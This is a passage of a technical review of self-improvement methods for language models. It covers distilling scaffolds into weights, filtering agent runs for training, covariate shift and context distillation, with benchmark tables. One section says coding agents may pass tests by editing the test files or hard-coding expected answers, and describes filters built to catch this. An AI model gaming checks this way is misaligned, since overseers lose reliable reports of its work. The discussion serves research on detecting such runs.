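In each round, the model writes four shorter versions of every proof, and Lean rejects any that no longer prove the statement. The shortest valid version replaces the old proof in the collection for the next round. Training uses only versions that cut the length by at least a fifth, which stops the model from learning trivial edits. From the second round on, training also pairs the original proof with the latest short one, so the model learns to make several rounds of cuts at once.

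Gu and colleagues tested each round's model on proofs from two benchmarks, miniF2F and the much harder PutnamBench. This table gives the average reduction in length from one attempt and from the best of 32:

| Model | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| After round 1 | 33.4% | 67.0% | 5.2% | 22.5% |
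| After round 2 | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| After round 3 | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Reinforcement learning after round 2 | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

Before training, taking the best of 32 attempts instead of a single attempt raised the miniF2F score by 38.6 points. If that counts as the scaffold gain, the first round's retained share was 41%, because it added 15.8 points to the single-attempt score. After three rounds, a single attempt still scored lower than the original model's best of 32. The best-of-32 score also rose, so each round started with a better teacher. But the single-attempt gains on miniF2F shrank from 15.8 points to 11.7 and then 3.9, while those on PutnamBench stayed between 1.3 and 1.7.

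Reinforcement learning improved single-attempt scores the most, and on miniF2F it raised the model's single-attempt score above the original best-of-32 score. But on PutnamBench it lowered the best-of-32 score from 24.7% to 21.1%, because the model's attempts had become better on average but less varied, so making many attempts helped less.

### Does training widen what a model can solve?

Loss of variety is part of a broader objection to the approach. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already write. They compared models before and after such training in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the original models overtook them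 as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts each on a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, the original version of a 32-billion-weight model solved about 9% more problems than the trained one. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) steadily fell.

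Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the original model, and found that they were typical of what the original was already likely to write. On AIME, the original model could solve almost every problem that the trained model solved, given enough attempts.

The derivation above predicts part of this result, since filtering can't create a solution the model never writes. But the derivation doesn't predict that pass@k will fall, because ideal filtering makes every correct solution more likely. The fall probably comes from drawing too few samples. Yue and colleagues drew eight per problem, which will usually miss a solution the model writes 1% of the time. Training on the other problems still changes the weights, and it can make that rare solution rarer. Drawing 32 samples helped slightly, though the original model still had a higher pass@k at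 large k. With ReST-EM, Singh and colleagues found that the trained model had a higher pass@k than the original at every k they tested. They drew more samples per problem and ran only a few cycles, starting each cycle's training from the original model.

One reply is that pass@k counts the original model's lucky guesses as successes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. By this measure, the trained model was ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The reply is reasonable for mathematics problems, whose answers are often small whole numbers. It is weaker for programming, where Yue and colleagues found the same pattern even though guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible. They also read each model's solutions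 to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found valid reasoning for 24 of the original model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25.

Others argue that the training runs were too short. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged reinforcement learning on a model with 1.5 billion weights, with periodic resets to keep training stable. Scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% in logic puzzles. These gains are large for a small model, but they don't settle the dispute, because a model's score can also rise substantially when it becomes more likely to produce solutions it could already find. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved each of them within 64 attempts. The paper concludes that short training runs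 mainly draw out abilities the model already has, and that longer runs can add modest improvements in reasoning.

The clearest increase in pass@256 came with outside help. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, start from the way common algorithms score attempts. The algorithm compares each attempt with the average for the same problem:

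advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai and colleagues therefore used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at or just beyond the model's limit. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these problems, then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 points higher than the original models' across five models. Reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered it by 0.5 points. These results support Yue and colleagues' findings on ordinary training and their finding that distillation from a stronger model can widen the range of problems a student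 solves.

A loop may not need new solutions in this strict sense to make progress, though. In the ten-step proof example, where the model chooses a good step half the time, 64 complete attempts have about a 6% chance of including a success. If training on easier problems raises the chance of a good step to 80%, a single attempt succeeds 11% of the time, and 64 attempts will almost certainly include a success. The original model could have found the proof with thousands of attempts, so the proof isn't new by Yue and colleagues' definition. But a trainer limited to 64 attempts now has a solution to train on that the original model probably wouldn't have produced. Similarly, in STaR's arithmetic experiment without hints, the model usually learned to add numbers of a given length only after it had mastered numbers one digit shorter. This kind of progress stops at problems that need a step the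 model never takes, and it reverses if training makes rare but necessary steps rarer.

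## How are whole agent runs turned into training data?

A coding agent's run alternates between the model's commands and the output of its tools, often for dozens of turns, whereas a worked solution to a mathematics problem is a single text written by the model. The trainer therefore has to choose which parts of each run the student should imitate, as well as which runs to keep.

### From a task to a training example

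*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces 2,438 training tasks built from real changes to 11 Python projects. Each task has a written description of the problem, the project's code from that time, and tests that the developers' fix passes. Getting the old code to run took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 processor-core hours, which helps explain why few such collections existed.

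The agent attempts a task several times inside a scaffold. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and a command, such as opening a file, and the scaffold adds the output to the model's input. A successful SWE-Gym run has about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens. At the end, a program runs the tests on the agent's patch, and the trainer discards the run if any test fails. *SWE-World* (2026) avoids running tests by having a trained model judge the patch, but that model can be wrong in cases that a real test would settle.

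The student should learn to write the commands in a run, but it has no need to predict what the tools return. The trainer therefore multiplies each token's contribution to the loss by a mask, m:

loss = −Σ m × log p(token | everything before it)

The mask is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens from the tools. The student still reads the tool output, because its next command depends on it. *Let It Flow* (2025) also sets the mask to 0 for failed tool calls, so the student sees the error message without learning to make the call that caused it.

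Long runs may not fit into the text length used for training. Dropping them is easy but removes the hardest tasks first. *WebResearcher* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead splits a web-research run into rounds. In each round, the model receives only the question, its own report on the findings so far, and the latest tool result. It then writes an updated report and the next action. Each round becomes a separate short training example, and a run can have a hundred rounds without the input growing. However, if the model leaves a fact out of its report, it has to search again to recover it. Cutting up a finished run is riskier because an action may depend on something outside the window, which would teach the student to act without a reason. *Let It Flow* deals with a related problem by masking turns that the scaffold had pruned from the history.

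The last step is to remove instructions that only the teacher needed. Many scaffolds show the model several worked examples before each task. If the training text leaves them out, the student learns to act as though they were in its prompt. *FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) did this with a search agent built on GPT-3.5. The time per question fell from 9.0 to 2.7 seconds because the model no longer had to process the examples.

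The student usually keeps the tools, though, and the agent scores in this section come from models working inside a scaffold. So training on agent runs mostly transfers the benefit of picking the best of several attempts, or the better decisions of a stronger model, but doesn't remove the need for the scaffold.

### What a passing run can still contain

Tests check only the final patch. An agent may pass them by guessing which line to change, without finding out why the program failed. It may also edit the tests, or write code that detects the test inputs and returns the expected answers. If such a run goes into the training data, the student model learns these habits along with the useful ones.

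*From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) describes several rules for filtering agent runs. One discards any run in which the agent changed a file in the task's test patch. Others remove runs with three or more errors in the editing tool, or with a turn that doesn't contain exactly one tool call. In the first stage, where the agent couldn't execute code, filtering reduced about a million runs to 600,000. Rules like these catch tampering with test files, but not a patch that hard-codes the expected answers, because the agent can write one without changing the tests.

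Runs with many wasted steps can harm the student even when they pass every test. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, looked for passing runs that contained the same command three times in a row, or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row. These made up only 8.5% of the data in their experiment with a 7-billion-weight student. The student scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Lite before training, 11% after training on all the data, and 17% after training with these runs removed. Long loops have a large influence because every repetition adds more tokens that push the weights in the same direction.

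The training data also needs to include some mistakes, because the student will make its own and has to recover from them. *RubricEM* (2026) therefore rejects a research run with two consecutive tool errors but keeps a run with a single error followed by a recovery.

The number of agent runs kept per task also needs a cap, like the one in ReST-EM, so that easy tasks don't dominate the data. Pan and colleagues kept at most two successful runs per task, preferring those with the fewest turns. Training on these runs worked slightly better than training on all the successful ones.

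### Using the runs that fail

Most runs on hard tasks fail, but many of the failed runs contain much correct work. In *MAI-UI Technical Report*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained agents that operate phone apps by looking at the screen. A model judges each failed run and keeps the steps before the first mistake. *WEFT* (2026) repairs failed runs of jobs made of several smaller tasks. When one task fails, the program restores the files and databases to their state just before that task and lets the teacher retry only that task. As in the tree search for proofs, this works only if something can check each part.

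Another option is to keep the whole failed run but mask the bad steps. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, had a second model judge every step. Discarding failed runs raised their agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, by 2.4 points. Keeping them with the wrong steps masked raised it by 3.7 points, to 32.2%. The two methods differ by six or seven tasks, so chance could account for the gap. *FailForge* (2026) questions whether such judgements work well on large codebases, because a wrong decision may cause no visible trouble until much later. It focuses on tasks where every run fails, for which ordinary filtering leaves no training data.

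### Runs made by a stronger model

Most of the large gains come from training a model to imitate a better one. In 2023, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on 500 successful GPT-4 runs that used a Google search tool. On HotpotQA, a test that requires combining several facts, Llama-2-7B rose from 14.8% to 26.2%. GPT-3.5 rose from 31.4% to 39.2%, closing about three quarters of its gap to GPT-4, which scored 42.0% with the same prompting method. The trained GPT-3.5 also coped better when the search returned nothing half of the time, scoring 33.6% compared with 20.8% for the untrained version.

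SWE-Gym applied the approach to coding agents in 2024. Pan and colleagues collected 491 successful runs from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to train a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. Its score rose from 3.0% to 15.3% on SWE-bench Lite and from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores were still rising when all the runs had been used, so the limit was the cost of sampling more.

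Later projects mainly increased the amount of training data. *SWE-smith* (2025) generated 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, and a 32-billion-weight model trained on about 5,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Lauffer and colleagues got only 36.4% when they tested the same model, so a gap of a few points between two papers means little. In *Marathoner* (2026), the teacher Kimi K3 worked on 53,000 tasks in each of three scaffolds. The trainers kept the 40,820 runs that passed every test and trained on sequences of up to 256,000 tokens. If Kimi K3 ran each task once per scaffold, about a quarter of its runs succeeded.

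A larger set of tasks doesn't always produce a better model. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that training on distilled runs from a large set of real tasks raised a 30-billion-weight Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 22.0% to 64.0%. With the same recipe, SWE-smith's tasks gave slightly worse results than the much smaller SWE-Gym set. According to the paper, this is because models learn less from SWE-smith's synthetic tasks than from real ones.

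A self-improvement loop requires a model to learn from its own runs. None of these methods does this, because the runs come from a separate teacher model that doesn't improve in turn.

### Runs made by the model itself

In an early attempt at such a loop, *ReST meets ReAct* (Aksitov, 2023) trained a search agent on its own runs for two rounds. The resulting small model performed comparably to the prompted large model the process started from, with about a hundredth of the weights. This saves a great deal of money, but it doesn't make the strongest model stronger.

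Pan and colleagues had less success with coding. They trained the 32-billion-weight model on the stronger models' 491 runs, then had it attempt each SWE-Gym task six times, which produced 868 successful runs. When they retrained the original model on both sets of runs, it scored 8.7% on SWE-bench Lite, down from 15.3% after training on the 491 runs alone.

They also tried a scaffold called MoatlessTools, which leads the model through fixed stages and so leaves it fewer decisions. Two cycles without a stronger teacher raised a 7-billion-weight model from 7.0% to 9.0% and then 10.0%. The 32-billion-weight model rose from 19.0% to 19.7% in the first cycle, a gain of two tasks out of 300, and did not improve in the second.

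The result was poor even though there was something to distil. After training on the stronger models' runs, the agent solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in one attempt and 42.8% within 16. Pan and colleagues suggest that a stronger starting model or a better training algorithm would have helped. Loops in the agent's own runs may have contributed, but they can't fully explain the result, because Lauffer and colleagues removed such loops and a 32-billion-weight model still got much worse when trained on its own successful runs.

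*daVinci-Agency* (2026) had a better result with GLM-4.6, a much stronger model. The paper's tasks are chains of up to five related changes from a project's history, and the agent has to build each change on its own earlier code. GLM-4.6 produces the runs and also compares each patch with the one the developers wrote. It scores the match from 0 to 1 and comments on the patch, and the agent can use these comments to revise up to three times. Only runs that score at least 0.8 go into the training data.

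An ablation (a comparison that removes one part of the method) trained GLM-4.6 on runs from 1,181 task descriptions with and without this filter:

| Test | Before training | Unfiltered runs | Filtered runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.608 | 0.090 | 0.618 |
| Toolathlon (using many tools) | 0.157 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 0.522 | 0.322 | 0.544 |
| τ²-bench retail (customer service) | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.632 |
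| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.169 |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.205 | 0.421 |

Training on unfiltered runs hurt the model far more than training on filtered runs helped it. Filtered runs raised the average score by 0.016 over the original model, and all of that gain came from SciCode. On the other four tests combined, the model did slightly worse than before training. The ablation is therefore strong evidence that a filter is necessary, but weak evidence that training on filtered runs improves the model.

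Training on the final dataset of just 239 runs, which averaged 85,000 tokens and 116 tool calls, improved GLM-4.6 from 0.608 to 0.632 on SWE-bench Verified and from 0.157 to 0.231 on Toolathlon. But training on a version built from 2,786 runs on single changes reduced its SWE-bench score to 0.166. The paper attributes this drop to the lack of tasks that build on one another, though that alone hardly explains why a model would lose most of an ability it already had. Training on 66,000 SWE-smith runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet also lowered the SWE-bench score, to 0.404.

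*daVinci-Agency* reasonably calls its method self-distillation, because no stronger model takes part. But the loop does get outside help, since the judge sees the developers' patch and its comments can pass on information that the agent couldn't have worked out for itself. Like STaR's hints, these comments let the training data include solutions that the model would rarely find unaided.

Zhou and colleagues deliberately mix the two kinds of data. In each round, the latest model attempts a large set of phone tasks, and its successful runs and the correct beginnings of others are combined with new runs by people and other agents. (UI-Voyager, another phone agent, is also trained in rounds.) Zhou and colleagues say the model's own filtered runs narrow the gap between pass@1 and pass@N, while the new runs raise pass@N. This fits the mathematics of filtering, which makes existing successes more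 frequent without creating new kinds. If they are right, a model trained only on its own runs will improve more slowly as pass@1 approaches pass@N, unless learning some tasks helps it solve others it couldn't before.

### Why imitation drifts in long runs

Training a student to copy complete teacher runs has another problem, which researchers call covariate shift. Even if the runs are perfect, they include only situations the teacher got into. Once the student makes a mistake the teacher wouldn't have made, it is in a situation the training data never covered, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

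Suppose a student has a 2% chance per turn of entering a situation unlike any it trained on, and never recovers once it does. On average, it spends about 4 turns of a 20-turn run in such situations, and about 13 turns of a 40-turn run. Doubling the length more than triples the number of these turns, so a small error rate that hardly matters in a short answer can ruin a long run.

Lauffer and colleagues measured this drift in students already trained on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs. They converted each run's history into a list of numbers representing its content, then compared students and teacher turn by turn. The distance between them fell slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, then grew more slowly.

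Their remedy, on-policy expert corrections, lets the student start the run and the teacher finish it:

1. The program picks a random turn between 0 and 30.
2. The student works on the task until that turn.
3. The teacher takes over, with the history rewritten in its own prompt and tool format. It doesn't know that another model took the earlier steps.
4. If the final patch passes the tests and the run contains no loops, the trainer keeps it but masks the student's part.

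In one of the runs, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the teacher then found it, wrote a patch and tested it. The training data therefore include examples of how to recover from the student's own mistakes. An older method, DAgger, also collects the teacher's advice on situations the student reaches, but only one action at a time. Here the teacher finishes the run, so tests can check the result.

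The 32-billion-weight student scored 31.2% on SWE-bench Verified before this training. It reached 36.0% after training on 3,000 more ordinary teacher runs. Training on 961 corrected runs and 961 ordinary ones brought it to 39.0%, and increasing the ordinary ones to 2,000 brought it to 40.0%. The student trained on the half-and-half mixture solved 23 more of the 500 tasks than one trained on about the same number of ordinary runs alone. That's a useful gain, though each score has a standard error of about two points.

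Removing the mask on the student's part lowered the score from 40.0% to 31.8%, which eliminated nearly all the improvement, but the 7-billion-parameter student scored the same with and without the mask.

The teacher in the larger experiment was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these gains again come from a stronger model. Lauffer and colleagues point out that the teacher could instead use extra computation, such as choosing the best of many attempts, or privileged information, such as hints. If the teacher were the student model itself with this help, the method would become a form of expert iteration that starts from the student's own mistakes.

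## How can a model learn to act as if it still had the extra context?

Much of what a scaffold does is put useful text in the model's prompt, such as instructions, worked examples or notes on earlier failures. Context distillation trains the model to answer as if that text were still in its prompt. The teacher and the student start as the same model, but only the teacher's prompt contains the extra text, which researchers call privileged context.

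### From the prompt to the weights

In an early version from Anthropic, Askell, Bai and colleagues wrote 14 conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021). A model given these in its prompt behaved like the assistant, but their 4,600 words took up much of the text it could read at once.

Training directly on the conversations has a different effect from prompting with them. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt expects 64 to come next. A model trained on the list becomes more likely to write such lists, but it has no reason to start a new text with 64. They therefore trained the model to reproduce the effect of the prompt:

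loss = KL(p₀(X | C), p(X))

Here p₀ is the original model, C is the set of conversations, X is ordinary text from a large collection, and p is the model in training. People preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53% of the time, so distillation preserved nearly all of the prompt's effect.

In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) applied the method to skills. On ten language tasks, a model scored 43.4 with instructions and examples in its prompt and 9.0 without them. After distillation, it scored 34.7 without them, keeping 75% of the gain while processing 11 times fewer tokens. Distilling four worked examples of database queries into a model also produced higher accuracy than ordinary training on the same examples (22.1% compared with 13.4%).

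The teacher can also write out its steps while the student learns only the final answer. One small model could at first add eight-digit numbers only by writing out the steps. After this training, it could add them directly with 95% accuracy. In a larger general-purpose model, accuracy without written steps rose only from 1% to 17%, probably because addition made up about 13% of its training data. Snell and colleagues had mixed in other tasks to prevent forgetting.

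### Whose text, and which direction

These methods train the student on text that it didn't write, which can cause the same drift that Lauffer and colleagues measured in coding agents. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, therefore let the student write the answer y to a problem x without the context c. The teacher then reads c, x and the student's answer, and gives its own probabilities for each next token. Training reduces

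loss = the average over tokens t of KL(π_student(· | x, y before t), π_teacher(· | c, x, y before t))

Scoring an answer takes little compute because the teacher doesn't have to generate any text. For each token in the answer, training moves the student's probability toward the teacher's, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives the whole answer a single reward.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Forward KL puts the teacher first and weights each token by its probability under the teacher, so it heavily penalises a student that gives low probability to any token the teacher makes likely. Reverse KL, which Ye and colleagues use, weights each token by its probability under the student, so it heavily penalises a student that gives high probability to tokens the teacher makes unlikely.

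Suppose the teacher gives two good next steps a probability of 49.5% each and a bad one 1%. One student puts 98% on one good step and 1% on each of the other steps, while a second gives all three the same probability. Forward KL is 1.59 for the first student and 0.36 for the second, so minimising it favours the second, which takes the bad step a third of the time. Reverse KL is 0.63 for the first and 0.91 for the second, so minimising it favours the first, which loses some variety but takes the bad step only 1% of the time. A student that matched the teacher exactly would score zero on both, so the choice matters when the student can't do that, perhaps because it is too small or lacks the teacher's information.

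Ye and colleagues tested the method with lessons that a model had written after earlier attempts at similar problems, using the lessons that worked best on a separate set of problems. This table gives the percentage solved:

| Task and model | No lessons | Lessons in the prompt | Earlier context distillation | On-policy context distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
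| Frozen Lake (a grid game), Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |

Both kinds of student did better than the original model with the lessons in its prompt, so the retained share was above 100%. The advantage of the on-policy method is less certain, because each game score comes from 128 test maps and has a standard error of about four points. The earlier method also used forward KL, so the comparison can't separate the effect of on-policy training from the effect of changing the loss.

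### Demonstrations, feedback and lessons

Several groups proposed related methods in 2026 that differ mainly in what they show the teacher. In self-distillation from demonstrations, by Shenfeld and colleagues, the teacher sees an example of the task done well. The student makes its own attempt and learns from the teacher's probabilities along it, so it doesn't have to copy the example word for word. In SDPO, by Hübotter and colleagues, the teacher sees feedback. According to Wu, Kuang and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, this can be an error message from a tool or, when there is none, the best of several attempts at the same problem. The feedback contains some information about where an attempt went wrong, and the teacher's token probabilities pass this on to the student in more detail than a single mark for failure could.

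Online experiential learning, or OEL, uses lessons from the model's own past. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, designed it for companies that can collect records of their models at work but can't rerun users' environments. One cycle has four steps:

1. The model plays a set of games without being told the rules.
2. It reads the records one at a time and writes down lessons that might help in other games, adding them to a growing list. It does this ten times to produce ten lists.
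3. The trainer cuts a second set of records at every point where the model had to respond. The student writes a new response at each point without seeing any lessons.
4. A frozen copy of the model reads one of the lists and scores the response token by token, and training moves the student towards its probabilities.

The student writes only one response at a time, so training doesn't require running the game. The responses are on-policy, but the situations come from the model as it was before training. If the student starts to play differently, it isn't trained on the new situations it would reach.

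With lessons in the prompt, the success rate rose as the list grew and then levelled off, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the prompt filling up. Distillation raised the success rate above that level. They explain that the teacher works like a reward model, scoring responses in many situations that its lessons never covered. OEL uses no numerical reward, but the games' text output shows whether the player reached the goal or fell into a hole, which is clearer feedback than most users give. Dong and colleagues report further gains from repeating the cycle, although OEL and SDPO can both collapse over several cycles.

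### Search-E1

Search agents are a harder test, because the student has to learn when to look for information as well as how to use it. Liang, Ma and Chen (2026), in *Search-E1*, trained Qwen2.5 models to answer factual questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia up to four times. Each cycle alternates reinforcement learning and distillation:

1. The model practises with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each attempt with the average for its question. The only reward is for a final answer that matches the reference.
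2. The resulting model attempts each question it practised on five more times. The program picks the correct run with the fewest searches.
3. The program removes everything from this run except the search queries and puts them, in order, in the teacher's prompt.
4. The student answers the question without seeing the queries. Training then reduces the forward KL between teacher and student at every token the student wrote.
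5. The program drops questions that the model answered correctly all five times, and the next cycle begins.

After three cycles of reinforcement learning and distillation, the model with 3 billion weights averaged 0.440 across seven tests, where 1 would mean that every answer matched the reference. The 7-billion-weight model reached 0.482 after two cycles. The first round of reinforcement learning brought the smaller model to 0.415. The three distillation stages added 0.006, 0.005 and 0.003, and the later rounds of reinforcement learning added the rest. Reinforcement learning alone reached 0.426 on the same three-round schedule. When Liang and colleagues ran it for as many steps as the full method, it peaked at 0.427 and then fell to 0.422, so the extra training steps don't explain the full method's higher score.

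The ablation on the 3-billion-weight model replaced one part of the method at a time:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.440 |
| A random correct run in place of the shortest | 0.435 |
| One distillation stage after all the reinforcement learning | 0.432 |
| Keeping questions the model always answers correctly | 0.432 |
| The longest correct run in place of the shortest | 0.431 |
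| Reusing the runs from the first cycle | 0.430 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the selected runs | 0.428 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.426 |
| Teacher sees the whole run, including passages and answer | 0.420 |

One of the seven tests has only 125 questions. That test alone gives the seven-test average a standard error of about 0.006, so the smallest differences in the table mean little. The benefit over reinforcement learning alone is better supported, because a similar gap (0.520 compared with 0.507) appears on the three tests that usually need one search, each of which has thousands of questions.

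Distillation also made the model's attempts more alike, which gave the next round of reinforcement learning less variety to learn from. In the second cycle, running distillation to the end raised the score on held-out questions to 0.438, but reinforcement learning from that point reached only 0.432. Reinforcement learning from an earlier checkpoint, which had kept 86% of its original randomness, reached 0.437. The student that scores best may therefore be a poor starting point for the next cycle, so Liang and colleagues stop distillation before randomness falls below 85%.

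### When the teacher has seen the answer

The last row of the ablation is surprising, since the teacher with the most information produced the worst student. Liang and colleagues varied what the teacher could see and measured how the student then searched:

| Added to the teacher's prompt | Average score | Searches per question | Searches that found the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.426 | 2.05 | 52.0% |
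| Queries | 0.440 | 2.12 | 54.3% |
| Queries in shuffled order | 0.431 | 2.09 | 51.8% |
| Queries and the final answer | 0.425 | 1.91 | 48.7% |
| Queries and the passages they found | 0.428 | 1.74 | 50.1% |
| The whole run | 0.420 | 1.38 | 46.2% |

A teacher with the answer in its prompt has little need to search, so it assigns a high probability to answering immediately. The student learns to answer immediately too, even though its prompt doesn't contain the answer.

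Wu and colleagues found a larger difference between teacher and student in agents that search the live web. On 50 training questions, their model got 46% right and took 17.7 turns on average. When its prompt included short pieces of evidence, it got 82% right in 3.5 turns, and when the prompt also included the answer, it got 96% right in 2.4 turns. They then distilled from a teacher that saw the evidence. After 50 training steps, the student scored 11.8% on part of BrowseComp, a test of hard web searches, compared with 12.8% for reinforcement learning alone. The student also stopped sooner, after 30.9 turns instead of 36.1.

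A small example shows why better training wouldn't solve this. Suppose the student can't tell from a question whether the answer is Lima or Quito. The teacher's prompt contains "Lima" in half of such cases and "Quito" in the other half. Each time, the teacher gives 98% probability to the answer it was shown, 1% to the other city and 1% to searching. Under forward KL, the student does best by matching the average of the teacher's two distributions, so it names each city 49.5% of the time and searches 1% of the time. Under reverse KL, it searches about 5% of the time. Both students have learned to guess, although searching would have found the answer. With real training questions, the student could also memorise the answers, but that wouldn't help with new questions.

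The problem therefore depends on whether the student could have worked out the privileged information for itself. General instructions and the rules of a game apply to every problem, so the weights can store them, whereas an answer applies to only one question. Search queries fall in between. A capable student could write the first query from the question alone, but a later one may contain a name that an earlier search found. Removing the passages and the answer doesn't stop this leak completely, though in Search-E1 it was enough to keep the student searching.

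### A student that never catches up

Yang, Meng and Wen (2026) report a more complete failure in *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* They started from the untrained 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model and used much the same questions and search system as Liang and colleagues. The teacher was the current student with a correct run from another attempt in its prompt, and they used no separate reinforcement learning stage. Accuracy during training stayed near zero for long periods.

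Yang and colleagues tested both models and found that the teacher was often better than the student, so a weak teacher can't be the whole explanation. They also found that the student had started writing much the same reasoning and searches for every question. Its runs looked varied but had little to do with the question, so comparing the teacher's and student's probabilities no longer gave useful corrections. The method also needs at least one correct run per question to build a teacher. As the student got worse, fewer questions had one, which left even less to learn from.

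Part of the problem was that the teacher changed whenever the student did. Yang and colleagues tried freezing the teacher or making it a moving average of past students, with 95% of the old average and 5% of the new student at each step. Both made training more stable, and the moving average worked better. The final model averaged 0.206 on the seven tests, up from 0.114 before training but far below the 0.348 that reinforcement learning alone achieved. Combining distillation and reinforcement learning in a single update gave worse results than reinforcement learning alone.

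Showing the teacher a whole run probably doesn't account for all of this. Liang and colleagues did the same in one version of Search-E1 and scored only 0.006 lower than with reinforcement learning alone. But their student could already search well before distillation began, their teacher stayed fixed during each stage, and reinforcement learning between stages kept rewarding correct answers. The fixed teacher probably helped, since freezing the teacher also made training more stable for Yang and colleagues. The other two differences may matter as well, because even Yang and colleagues' better remedy, the moving average, left the model far behind reinforcement learning alone.

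### Ways around the problem

Limiting what the teacher sees, as Search-E1 does, is the most direct remedy. Wu and colleagues instead let the teacher see the evidence but stop the student from imitating it. In their method, SSPO, the reward alone decides whether training makes a run more or less likely. The teacher only adjusts the size of the change at each step of a failed run, where a step is a piece of reasoning with its tool call. When the reward calls for a penalty, training multiplies it by

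weight = the smaller of (P_student ÷ P_teacher) and (1 + ε)

P_student and P_teacher are the probabilities that each model gives to the whole step, and ε is a small constant that limits the increase. If the teacher gives a step twice the probability that the student does, the penalty halves. A sensible search in a run that later went wrong therefore loses less probability than a careless one. Successful runs get no adjustment, which helps preserve their variety.

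After 50 steps, SSPO scored 14.5% on the BrowseComp questions and took 37.5 turns, so the agent no longer stopped early. Weighting each token separately scored only 11.8%. After 100 steps, SSPO averaged 46.0 over three web-search tests, compared with 43.6 for reinforcement learning alone. But SSPO relied on evidence that a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had collected. When the teacher knew only that the student's answer was wrong, the score was 12.4%, slightly below reinforcement learning alone. SSPO is therefore a better way to use outside help, but these results don't yet show that a search agent can provide that help for itself.

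Two other proposals do not use a teacher that sees extra context. *RISE* takes the change that reinforcement learning has made to the model since an earlier version and extends it further in the same direction. The result is a teacher that sees the same prompt as the student. The paper reports better results than both reinforcement learning and on-policy self-distillation in mathematics, science, programming and agent tasks.

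In *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) have a coding agent attempt a task, read the record and any feedback, and explain what it should learn from the attempt. They then train the model to write that explanation with everything it originally saw still in the prompt, but the method helps only if learning to explain past actions also improves future ones. A 4-billion-parameter model rose from 44.2% to 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified after 20 updates, compared with 48.0% after 40 updates of reinforcement learning. The two trained models differ by only six tasks out of 500, so the result shows at most that training on explanations can be competitive with reinforcement learning.

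Light and colleagues also trained the model on single tasks that it had failed 64 times in a row. On two of these, its success rate reached 1.75% and 3.29%. They present this as learning without initial success, but a model that already had those success rates would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time on the first task and about 12% of the time on the second.

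## Can the trained model match the scaffolded system that taught it?

Papers give conflicting answers to this question, partly because they compare different scores. Three comparisons are useful:

1. The student alone and the teacher, which is the original model in its scaffold. If they score the same, the developer can drop the scaffold.
2. The student alone and the original model alone. If the student scores higher, training helped, though perhaps for reasons unrelated to the scaffold.
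3. The student in the scaffold and the teacher. If the student scores higher, the next cycle starts with a better teacher.

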